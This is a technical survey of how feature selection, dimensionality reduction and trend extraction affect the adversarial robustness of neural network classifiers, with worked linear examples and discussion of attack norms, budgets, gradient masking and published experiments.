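# Feature selection, dimensionality reduction and the adversarial robustness of neural networks

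## What the question asks and how robustness is measured

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a minute of sensor readings, to one of several classes. Neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples, and a good one is accurate on new inputs of the same kind but may still be easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. A model is robust to the extent that changes that fool it are hard to find or have to be large. Most practitioners preprocess their data before training by dropping features, compressing the data or smoothing it, mainly to save training time and avoid overfitting. It is still unsettled whether these steps also make the network easier or harder to fool. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) calls the effect "insufficiently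 explored".

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. This is about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person can't see it. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as shown in the picture reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

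Goodfellow and colleagues explain this as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model scores an input x by the weighted sum w·x. An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε can shift the score most by moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of features and m is the average size of a weight. For a 28×28 image (784 pixels) with weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.28. The attack is effective because its many tiny changes all push the score in the same direction, which is one reason to suspect that the number of input features affects robustness.

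This report covers evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes inputs after training, and not poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data.

### Three kinds of preprocessing

Feature selection keeps some of the original features and drops the rest. The crudest rule keeps the features that vary most. Another scores each feature by its relevance to the label, for instance by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the class. A third uses importance scores from a trained model. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and records how far accuracy falls, and recursive elimination repeatedly drops the weakest feature and retrains. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, sort the methods by their relation to the learning algorithm. Filter methods don't use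 it, wrapper methods retrain it on each candidate subset, and embedded methods select features during training. Their example of an embedded method is Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many to zero.

Principal component analysis (PCA) drops directions in the data instead of features. It centres the data, computes the covariance matrix, and finds its eigenvectors, which are orthogonal directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. The user keeps the top k and describes each input by its coordinates along them. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) needed 331 components to retain 99% of the variance in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Every component is a weighted sum of all the pixels, so an attacker can still use any pixel. PCA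 also does not use the labels.

Trend extraction applies to time series. An exponential moving average replaces each reading with a weighted average of that reading and the previous average. Candlestick charting, which comes from financial markets, replaces a window of readings with its first, highest, lowest and last values. *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (Alemany and Pissinou, 2020) compared feature selection, dimensionality reduction and trend extraction on data from body-worn sensors.

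Whichever kind the practitioner chooses, the pipeline has the same form:

1. Fit the transformation T on the training data (decide which features to keep, or compute the components).
2. Apply T to the training data.
3. Train a network g on the output.
4. Pass every later input through the same T before it reaches g.

The classifier in use is therefore the combination f(x) = g(T(x)). Step 4 matters for security because an attacker's altered input also goes through T.

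### Norms, budgets and attacks

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and its value is meaningful only for a stated norm. The three common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any one feature; ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the whole change; and ℓ0, the number of features changed. A change of 0.03 to one feature and 0.04 to another measures 0.04 in ℓ∞, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ0.

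The right norm depends on the data. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest ℓ0 for yes-or-no features, where a change of 0.04 has no meaning. They concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, since a malware author only needs the program to keep working. They still defend testing with these attacks, arguing that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

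Researchers choose the size of ε by convention. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, report that studies of MNIST typically use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 or 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the usual values are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Risse and colleagues know of no published reasons for these choices.

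Three attacks recur throughout the literature:

- Fast gradient sign takes one step of size ε in every feature, in the direction that increases the model's loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L).
- Projected gradient descent, as *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) defines it, repeats that step many times and projects the result back inside the budget.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty for as long as the correct class still wins.

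Attacks differ considerably in strength. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that fast gradient sign was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only test, because many defences that stop it almost completely fail against stronger attacks.

### What the attacker knows

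A white-box attacker knows the model and its preprocessing in full. When the preprocessing multiplies the input by a matrix B, as PCA does, the gradient with respect to the original input is Bᵀ times the gradient with respect to the reduced features. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore add B to the front of the network as an extra layer and attack the combined network.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a substitute model and then tries it on the real one. This often works because different models tend to share adversarial examples. But if only the real model has a PCA step, part of the change will lie along directions that PCA discards. That part is removed before the input reaches the network, which can make the attack fail. A drop in transfer success after adding PCA is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knew about the PCA step would have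 put the whole change in directions that PCA keeps.

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, and full knowledge of the defence does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Suppose a defence rounds each input value to the nearest tenth. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack run through it gets no useful direction and stalls, even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. An adaptive attacker would substitute a smooth function for the rounding when computing gradients. A useful check for masking is to run an attack that needs no gradients. If it beats the white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues take that as strong evidence of masking. They think an evaluation that uses only non-adaptive attacks has very limited value, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) likewise treats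 a strong adaptive evaluation as necessary for any convincing claim of robustness.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes papers for using each of the labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different situations. Because the labels are unreliable, it is safer to check for each result whether the attacker knew about the preprocessing.

### Input space and reduced space

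Many published results depend on whether the experimenter lets the attacker change the original input, which then passes through T, or change the output of T directly. The original features make up the input space, and the features after selection or projection make up the reduced space. An attack budget set in one space is not equivalent to the same budget in the other.

Rescaling alone is enough to show this. Take two sensor features, a heart rate that varies with a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute and an acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.1 g. The preprocessing divides each by its standard deviation, as is routine. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5 then permits the following:

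| Feature | ε = 0.5 on the original readings | ε = 0.5 on the rescaled features |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.5 beats per minute | 5 beats per minute |
| Acceleration | 0.5 g | 0.05 g |

The first attacker can barely change the heart rate but can shift the acceleration by five standard deviations, while the second can shift both by half a standard deviation. Two papers could therefore both report "ε = 0.5" but test very different attacks.

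How much the spaces differ depends on the transformation. With pure feature selection and no rescaling, they are equivalent in every norm, because the kept features pass through unchanged and the attacker gains nothing by changing the others. With PCA, they are equivalent in ℓ2 as long as the components are not rescaled and the altered pixels stay within their legal range. This is because projection onto orthogonal directions never lengthens a change, and the attacker can produce any change in the components with a pixel change of equal length. In ℓ∞, however, the spaces differ greatly under PCA. If a component weights all 784 pixels equally, moving each pixel by 0.1 moves that component by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Applying ε = 0.1 to the components instead limits the attacker to 1/28 of that movement along that direction.

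Averaging protects against ℓ2 perturbations but not against ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can move each of 20 readings by ε in the same direction, which moves their mean by ε. An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε moves the mean by at most ε/√20, or about 0.22ε.

It also matters whether the attacker could make the change at all. Carlini and colleagues note that research on adversarial examples often implicitly assumes that the attacker edits the model's input features directly. That is plausible for image pixels, but a malware detector extracts its features from a program by a process the attacker may not be able to reverse. An attack on candlestick features could set the highest value in a window below the lowest, which no actual series of readings would produce. For a security claim, the relevant attack is usually the one on the original input.

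### Two ways of measuring robustness

The first way to measure robustness is to fix the attacker's budget, ε, and count how many inputs the model classifies correctly or incorrectly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may use up to ε. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model then misclassifies, so it depends on which inputs are in the denominator. For example, a model might classify 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and an attack might flip 450 of those. Bhagoji and colleagues divide by the inputs that the full pipeline originally classified correctly, which gives 50%. Dividing by all 1,000 and counting the 100 original mistakes as successes gives 55%.

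Both robust accuracy and attack success rate should be reported alongside clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs. A model that gives every input the same label is useless, but it has an attack success rate of zero on the inputs it gets right because no change to an input can alter its output. Less extreme cases are more misleading because the results look plausible. Suppose a network has 95% clean accuracy and loses 60% of its correct answers under attack, while the same network after heavy feature reduction has 70% clean accuracy and loses half. The reduced network has a lower attack success rate, but its robust accuracy is also lower, at 35% against 38%. Such comparisons are very common because feature reduction discards information.

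The second way uses no fixed budget. It measures the distance from each input to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. This distance is called the robust radius, and studies report its average or median. The two approaches can rank models differently. Suppose every input has a radius of 0.2 for model A, while for model B half have 0.05 and half have 0.5. At ε = 0.1, A is robust on every input and B fails on half, yet B has the higher average radius, 0.275 against 0.2. The fixed-budget ranking also depends on ε. At ε = 0.3 it reverses, because A fails on every input and B still fails on only half.

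One can avoid the problem by plotting robust accuracy against every value of ε, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed. A fixed-budget score is the height of this curve at one point, and the average radius is the area under it. Risse and colleagues found that the curves cross in practice. On CIFAR-10, under ℓ∞ attacks, a network with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) had an error of 38% at ε = 1/255, compared with 43% for a network trained with a different robust loss. At ε = 8/255, the first network's error was 92% and the second's was 73%. Of 22 robustness papers they surveyed from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single budget.

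RobustBench, a common public ranking of robust models, still scores each model at one ε with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε and found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in rank under ℓ2. They also stress that an attack gives only an upper bound on the radius. A weak attack overestimates the radius, so a large measured value may reflect either a strong model or a weak attack.

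### Why people expect opposite answers

One expectation is that a network with fewer inputs is harder to attack, because the attacker has fewer values to change. The shift of ε·m·n above shrinks as n falls, provided the weights do not grow to compensate. Even features that carry little information about the class may let the attacker move the score. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) take this view in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* and argue for a version of PCA in which each component uses only a few features.

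The other expectation is that a model with fewer inputs relies on less evidence. A spam filter that uses a thousand words may still work after a spammer rewrites five of them. If the filter uses only ten words, rewriting five removes half of its evidence.

Bao and colleagues think that part of this disagreement comes from how robustness is measured. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten sevens from nines, and looked for the smallest successful attack. Measured by the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 norm), fooling the model with all 784 pixels took three times as much change as fooling a model with 10, so selection appeared to do harm. They then divided each distance by the largest distance possible with that number of features. By this measure the ten-pixel model was more robust in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, though it was about 4.5% less accurate. They argue for dividing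 because a proportionally larger change is easier to detect. That seems reasonable if somebody is running a detector. But a spammer who has to work to rewrite each word cares about the total change, and by that measure the smaller model is still easier to fool.

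## What removing input directions does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, one can calculate the smallest successful attack exactly, and so work out when dropping inputs helps and when it hurts. Most networks are almost linear near any given input, so the same quantities matter for them too, though a network's effective weights change with the input.

### The robust radius

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes the score w·x + b and predicts its sign. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. A change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ, and the attacker's best δ depends on the norm:

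- Under ℓ∞, the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. This is the shift ε·m·n from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument.
- Under ℓ2, the attacker moves in a straight line along w, and the score moves by ε‖w‖₂.
- Under ℓ0, with a cap c on the change to each feature, the attacker picks the features with the largest absolute weights. Each one moves the score by c times its absolute weight.

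The label flips when this movement uses up the margin. The robust radius is therefore the margin divided by a norm of the weights:

r∞(x) = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁ and r₂(x) = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₂.

The norm in the denominator is called the dual of the attacker's norm. Suppose w = (3, 4) and the margin is 10. An ℓ2 attacker needs a change of length 10/5 = 2, while an ℓ∞ attacker has to change both features by 10/7, or about 1.43. With more than two classes, there is one such distance for each wrong class. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate it from the difference between the weight vectors of that class and the correct class. The smallest distance is the radius.

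Dropping features reduces the norm of the weights. But the dropped features also contributed to the margin, so the radius increases only if the norm falls by a larger proportion than the margin.

If a linear map B such as PCA is applied before a linear classifier with weights w, the weights on the input that the attacker perturbs are Bᵀw. With PCA, these have the same ℓ2 norm as w, but their ℓ1 norm can be much larger when each component mixes many pixels. Steunou and colleagues use this in their robustness certificates for sparse PCA.

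### Why reduction cannot raise the best attainable robustness

Let T be any reduction and g any classifier of the reduced data. The composition g(T(x)) is a function of the original input x, so it is also a classifier of the original data. The most robust classifier of the original data is therefore at least as robust as the most robust classifier of the reduced data, provided we measure the attacker's budget in input space. This holds for every norm and every ε, even if T and g are nonlinear.

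Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that adding PCA by hand, as their defence does, "may seem futile", because the first layer of a neural network is already a linear function and a network trained on all the pixels could learn to apply PCA by itself. They answer that ordinary training optimises accuracy, and nothing leads it to pick that transformation. Dimensionality reduction can therefore help only by changing which classifier training finds.

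In principle, then, training differently on all the features, for instance with adversarial training, could match any robustness gained by removing input directions. Removing them may still be easier. This argument does not apply when the perturbation budget is measured in the reduced space.

### A case where reduction helps

A simple example has two equally common classes and two features that are independent and normally distributed within each class. The class means are +(2, 0.1) and −(2, 0.1), and the features' standard deviations are 1 and 0.02. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 2/1 = 2 and 0.1/0.0004 = 250.

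At the class mean, the margin is 2×2 + 250×0.1 = 29. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is about 250, so the radius is about 29/250 = 0.116. The second feature has nearly all the weight, and an attacker can shift it to the other class's mean with a change of 0.2.

Keeping only the first feature increases the radius at the class mean to 2, about 17 times as large, and lowers clean accuracy from almost 100% to 97.7%. PCA with one component would have nearly the same effect, because the direction of greatest variance in these data lies about two degrees from the first feature.

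The table gives the share of inputs that each classifier classifies correctly under the best possible ℓ2 attack. The last row shows the linear classifier that does best at ε = 0.2 when allowed to use both features.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.05 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 250), most accurate | almost 100% | 99.9% | under 0.01% |
| (1, 0), first feature only | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
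| (1, 0.57), most robust at ε = 0.2 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 96.6% |

Reduction keeps the classifier from failing at ε = 0.2, but lowers its accuracy by about 2.5 points at ε = 0.05. The two curves cross at about ε = 0.075. The last row illustrates the inclusion argument. At ε = 0.2, a classifier with both features is slightly more accurate than the reduced one on clean and attacked inputs, although training for accuracy alone would not have found it.

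### A case where it hurts

If a linear classifier uses 25 independent features, each with class means +1 and −1 and the same spread, equal weights are the most accurate choice. With every weight set to 1, the margin at the class mean is 25 and the ℓ2 norm of the weights is √25 = 5, so the radius is 25/5 = 5. With only 9 of the features, the margin is 9, the norm is 3 and the radius is 3.

The ℓ∞ radius is 1 both before the reduction (25/25) and after it (9/9). An ℓ0 attacker who can shift each chosen feature by 4 must overcome a margin of 25 before the reduction and 9 after it. The attacker therefore needs to change 7 features before and only 3 after, as with the spam filter that uses fewer words.

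Removing features can reduce ℓ∞ robustness even when the ℓ∞ radius at the class mean stays the same. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 2 within its class. Averaging 25 features leaves fewer inputs close to the boundary than averaging 9 does. With 25 features, clean accuracy is 99.4%, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 lowers it to 89.4%. With 9 features, the same attack lowers accuracy from 93.3% to 77.3%. An average radius or the radius at a typical point would not show the robustness lost by using fewer features.

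A feature's half-gap is half the distance between the class means along that feature. When every weight has the right sign and the classes are symmetric about zero, the ℓ∞ formula gives a radius at the class mean equal to the average half-gap, weighted by the absolute weights. Dropping a feature without changing the other weights therefore raises this radius exactly when the feature's half-gap is below that average. In the first example, the dropped feature had a half-gap of 0.1 and the other had 2, so the radius rose. Here all the half-gaps are equal, so dropping some features leaves the radius unchanged.

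### A linear map as a change of penalty

Bhagoji and colleagues show for one kind of linear classifier, the support vector machine (SVM), how preprocessing changes what training finds. An SVM minimises ½wᵀw plus a penalty for every training point whose margin is below 1. The first term keeps the weights small and is called the regulariser. Suppose an invertible matrix B transforms the data first:

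1. Training now looks for weights u on the transformed data, and minimises ½uᵀu plus the penalties for the scores uᵀBx + b.
2. In input space the classifier's weights are w = Bᵀu, so u = (Bᵀ)⁻¹w.
3. Substituting gives uᵀu = wᵀB⁻¹(Bᵀ)⁻¹w = wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

The penalties are the same function of w as before. The only difference is that the regulariser has changed from ½wᵀw to ½wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w. (The paper prints BBᵀ in place of BᵀB, which agrees when B is symmetric.)

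If B shrinks one feature to a tenth of its size, the penalty on a given weight for that feature becomes 100 times as large. PCA with a cutoff is the extreme case, in which any weight along a dropped direction has an infinite penalty. Bhagoji and colleagues also propose a gentler version, anti-whitening, which multiplies each principal component by a power of its standard deviation, so that weights on low-variance components are penalized more but remain available.

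The same algebra shows that whitening, a very common preprocessing step, has the opposite effect. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so a weight on an original component with variance λ is penalized in proportion to λ. PCA with whitening therefore makes it easier for the classifier to put large weights on the lowest-variance components that were kept, which works against the purpose of the cutoff.

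Bhagoji and colleagues expected an SVM trained on all the pixels to put large weights on low-variance principal components, since a component that varies little needs a large weight to influence the score. The trained weights on MNIST followed this pattern, except that the first component, which varies most, had the largest weight because it lies close to the line between the class means. After they used PCA to drop the low-variance components, the relation between variance and weight mostly disappeared. They argue that dropping these components hurts the attacker more than the classifier, because the classifier could use the discarded information only through large weights. They tested this claim with attacks on image and activity classifiers.

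The argument has a problem when applied to SVMs. If a flat boundary can separate the training data and the SVM allows no margin below 1, minimising wᵀw makes the smallest ℓ2 radius among the training points as large as any linear classifier can make it. PCA can then only reduce that radius or leave it unchanged. Any gain must come from non-separable data, a regulariser too weak to matter, or points further from the boundary. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee, and Bhagoji and colleagues note that the usual penalties on a network's weights do not follow this reasoning. For networks, they rely on an analogy with the linear case and on experiments.

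### Features that predict well and break easily

The second feature in the first example is a useful but non-robust feature, a concept that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines in general. In that paper, a feature is any function f of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label y, meaning that the expected value of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the expected value stays positive when an attacker changes each input, within a budget, to make y·f as low as possible. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) calls the expected value under attack the feature's robust usefulness. A useful but non-robust feature has a clearly positive expected value without the attack and a negative one under it.

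For a single input coordinate with half-gap μ and standard deviation s over both classes together, usefulness is μ/s and robust usefulness is (μ − ε)/s. With ε = 0.2, the first feature of the worked example has a usefulness of 0.89 and a robust usefulness of 0.80, while the second has 0.98 and −0.98. The second feature is the better predictor without an attack, but an attack makes it indicate the wrong class just as strongly.

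Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image classifiers use such features. In one experiment, they altered the CIFAR-10 training images but not the test images. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer for both. The new image contained the features that network used, and everything else in it was unrelated to the training image's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both on clean test images and under attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

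This is perhaps the strongest evidence that removing features can make a network more robust. However, the selection relied on a network that adversarial training had already made robust. Selecting features by a variance cutoff or a relevance score doesn't use that information.

A second experiment tested whether fragile features are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the labels look wrong. They trained new networks on these images and measured clean accuracy on the original test sets:

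| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A weakness of the random version is that the small changes might also carry faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to these traces. The fixed version is harder to explain this way because every image still contains the robust features of its old class. Learning from those features would lead the network to the wrong answer, yet its accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

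Some adversarial examples do not come from fragile features in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that do not transfer between models and from which a new network learns nothing about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another source, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If either account is even partly right, removing inputs will not remove all of the vulnerability.

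Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two normally distributed classes. The most accurate classifier measures distance in standard deviations, while the attacker's budget is in ℓ2 distance. They prove that this mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable. For a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when all directions have equal variance.

In the same model, robust training acts as if every direction had more variance. It replaces the true covariance matrix Σ with ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4), where I is the identity matrix and λ depends on the attacker's budget. A direction with almost no variance gets a variance of about 1/λ, and a direction with a large variance hardly changes. Setting 1/λ = 0.1 in the two-feature example gives weights in the ratio 1 to 0.56, very close to the most robust row of the table above. Robust training thus reduces the fragile feature's weight relative to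 the other's by a factor of more than 200, whereas PCA would remove the feature entirely.

### Measuring fragility component by component

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies linear classifiers on data whose features come in blocks with different variances. The attacker can perturb inputs more in some directions than in others. The worst attack lowers each margin by ε√(θᵀΣθ), up to a scaling constant, where θ is the weight vector and Σ describes how far the attacker can move an input in each direction. The reduction again depends on the dual norm of θ, here for a version of ℓ2 that weights directions differently.

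They split the error under attack into the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the attacker can make it get wrong. If an attack concentrates on directions that are unrelated to the label, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error without raising the ordinary error. Along directions that are related to the label, reducing one kind of error raises the other. Removing a direction is an extreme form of defence, so it should likewise reduce accuracy only if the direction is related to the label.

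To find the fragile directions in real data, Tanner and colleagues apply PCA, train a linear classifier on the components and score each component j by

Rⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢθⱼ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε√(θᵀΣθ).

The sum is component j's total contribution to the margins of all the training points, and the second term is the attacker's effect. As printed, the second term is the same for every component, so the ranking depends only on the contribution to the margin. A component with a large weight and a small half-gap can therefore rank above one with a small weight and a large half-gap, although the first is much easier to attack. A version that subtracted ε|θⱼ| per training point, using each component's own weight, would avoid this.

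They then called every component above a cutoff robust and the rest fragile, and compared attacks on each group with attacks on all the components. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they kept 500 components and separated odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. The ordinary error was 4.0%. Attacking all the components raised it to 6.4%, attacking only the fragile ones raised it to 6.0%, and attacking only the robust ones raised it to 4.3%. For two classes of CIFAR-10 with 2,500 components, attacking only the fragile components raised the error from 22.3% to 26.5%, as much as attacking all of them did.

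Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoffs by hand so that the fragile group would account for most of the boundary error. These figures therefore show that it is possible to divide the components this way, but not whether the score would identify the fragile ones in new data.

### Does low variance or low relevance mark a fragile feature?

PCA and variance filters remove the directions that vary least, which would make a classifier more robust if those directions were also the fragile ones, and to some extent they are. With two equally common classes, the total variance along a direction is the variance within the classes plus the square of half the distance between the class means. If the standard deviation along a direction is below ε, half that distance must be below ε too, so the direction on its own is non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Tanner and colleagues' training experiments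 are also consistent with this, since protecting all components equally, or the low-variance ones most, worked better than protecting the high-variance ones most.

The inference fails in several situations, though, including when many weak directions add up. A hundred directions with a half-gap of 0.1 each put the class means 1 away from the boundary in ℓ2, because 0.1 × √100 = 1. On MNIST, keeping 99% of the variance means dropping 453 components, and the variance figures don't measure how well those components together separate the digits.

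A variance filter can also discard a useful feature when one class is rare. Suppose 1% of the records in a network log are attacks, and a yes-or-no field is 1 for every attack and 0 for everything else. Its variance is 0.0099, while a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083. A variance filter would drop the field that predicts attacks perfectly and keep the random column. If the attacker cannot change the field, it is also the most robust feature in the data.

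Variance also depends on units. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of telling birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies a lot but overlaps between the classes, since some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little but is enough to identify the class. With wing length in millimetres, PCA with one component would give the beak almost no weight. Under an ℓ2 budget in the same units, adding a beak would use no more of the budget than lengthening a wing by one millimetre.

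Haldar and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the variance argument, that networks may be vulnerable because they use the low-variance direction too little. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, which is also the direction in which the data vary most, so it makes slow progress along the others. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, they derive a training time along the low-variance direction that grows with the square of the ratio of the two standard deviations. A ratio of 50, as in the two-feature example, makes that time 2,500 times as long. Meanwhile, the loss may already be close to zero, because the high-variance direction is enough to classify most of the data correctly.

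Slow learning can help or harm robustness, depending on the half-gap along the neglected direction. In the two-feature example it would protect the classifier, because the neglected direction is the fragile one. In Haldar and colleagues' setting, the classes are well separated along the neglected direction, so a classifier that has not finished learning it has a needlessly small radius. Removing that direction altogether would make the classes inseparable.

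They tested the idea by training convolutional networks on unaltered images for far longer than usual and attacking them with projected gradient descent under ℓ∞. Robust accuracy kept rising long after clean accuracy had levelled off. With an optimiser that adapts its step size to the curvature, it reached about 80% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that earlier work reported for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it reached about 60% at ε = 8/255 with an ordinary optimiser, above the 47% they cite for adversarial training. These numbers are surprisingly high, and gradient masking may have inflated them. When a network has trained for hundreds of epochs at almost zero loss, its gradients can be too small for the attack to follow. A gradient-free attack might reveal whether this happened.

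Direct measurements on networks also give mixed results. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared adversarial changes with the principal components of the training data. The changes were mostly outside the high-variance directions, as expected from the variance argument. But the components that individually contributed most to the changes were in the middle of the variance ranking, so removing only the lowest-ranked components would leave them in place.

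Relevance scores have a different problem, because correlation with the label, which Ilyas and colleagues call usefulness, is measured without an attacker. In the two-feature example, the fragile feature has a correlation of 0.98 and the sturdy one 0.89, so a filter that keeps only the most relevant feature keeps the fragile one and leaves a radius of 0.1. Conversely, a feature with a half-gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 10 within each class has a correlation of only 0.29. A relevance filter might well drop it, although an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can hardly affect it.

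Relevance filters help against features that carry no information. Training on a limited sample gives these features small accidental weights, which increase the norm of the weight vector but not the expected margin. Suppose one useful feature has class means of ±1 and a weight of 1, and 99 useless features have accidental weights of size 0.1. At either class mean, the distance to the decision boundary is 0.71 in ℓ2 and 0.09 in ℓ∞. Dropping the useless features raises both distances to 1.

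## What theory says about dimension and vulnerability

In the last example, 99 useless features made the classifier fragile. According to several theories, vulnerability grows more generally with the number of inputs or some other dimension of the data. If so, reducing the dimension should help. But some of the evidence compares different datasets, such as small pictures of digits and colour photographs, which can't show the effect of reducing the dimension of one dataset. A direct test of preprocessing has to compare the same data at two dimensions.

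### The square root of the input dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues' shift, ε·m·n, grows in proportion to n only if the average weight size m stays constant. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that m shrinks as n grows. Training normally starts from random weights with variance proportional to 1/n, so that the typical size of a neuron's output doesn't depend on its number of inputs. A typical weight is then about 1/√n, and the shift is ε·n/√n = ε√n. Doubling the side of an image quadruples n and so doubles the shift.

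Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same √n growth for deep networks. A small attack raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient, just as it moves a linear score by ε times the dual norm of the weights. In a network of fully connected or convolutional layers with random starting weights, each gradient coordinate shrinks like 1/√n, so the sum of their absolute values grows like √n. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient doesn't depend on n. The effect of an ℓ2 attack grows like √n only because they increase the ℓ2 budget in proportion to √n, to keep the change per pixel constant. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, their argument implies no effect of dimension.

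The proof assumes independent random weights and doesn't cover residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers. Its assumptions fail once training begins, so the evidence for trained networks comes from experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. They attacked the networks using white-box projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range. As image size increased, the gradient norm still grew with √n and the attack changed the predicted label on a larger share of test images, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and eventually removed it.

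This comparison uses the same data throughout but increases the dimension instead of reducing it. Copying pixels adds no information, and a network could undo it by averaging each block of copies. An ℓ∞ attacker can't change such an average by more than ε, so at every size there is a classifier as robust as the best one at 32 pixels. The extra vulnerability comes from ordinary training, which doesn't find that classifier.

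The researchers also merged ImageNet classes into a 12-class set of about 80,000 photographs, 256 pixels a side, and shrank the images to test real reduction. Vulnerability again depended on image size in much the same way. But adversarial training reached a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. Shrinking real photographs discards detail that the network could have used, so it may leave a practitioner who is willing to train adversarially with a worse trade-off.

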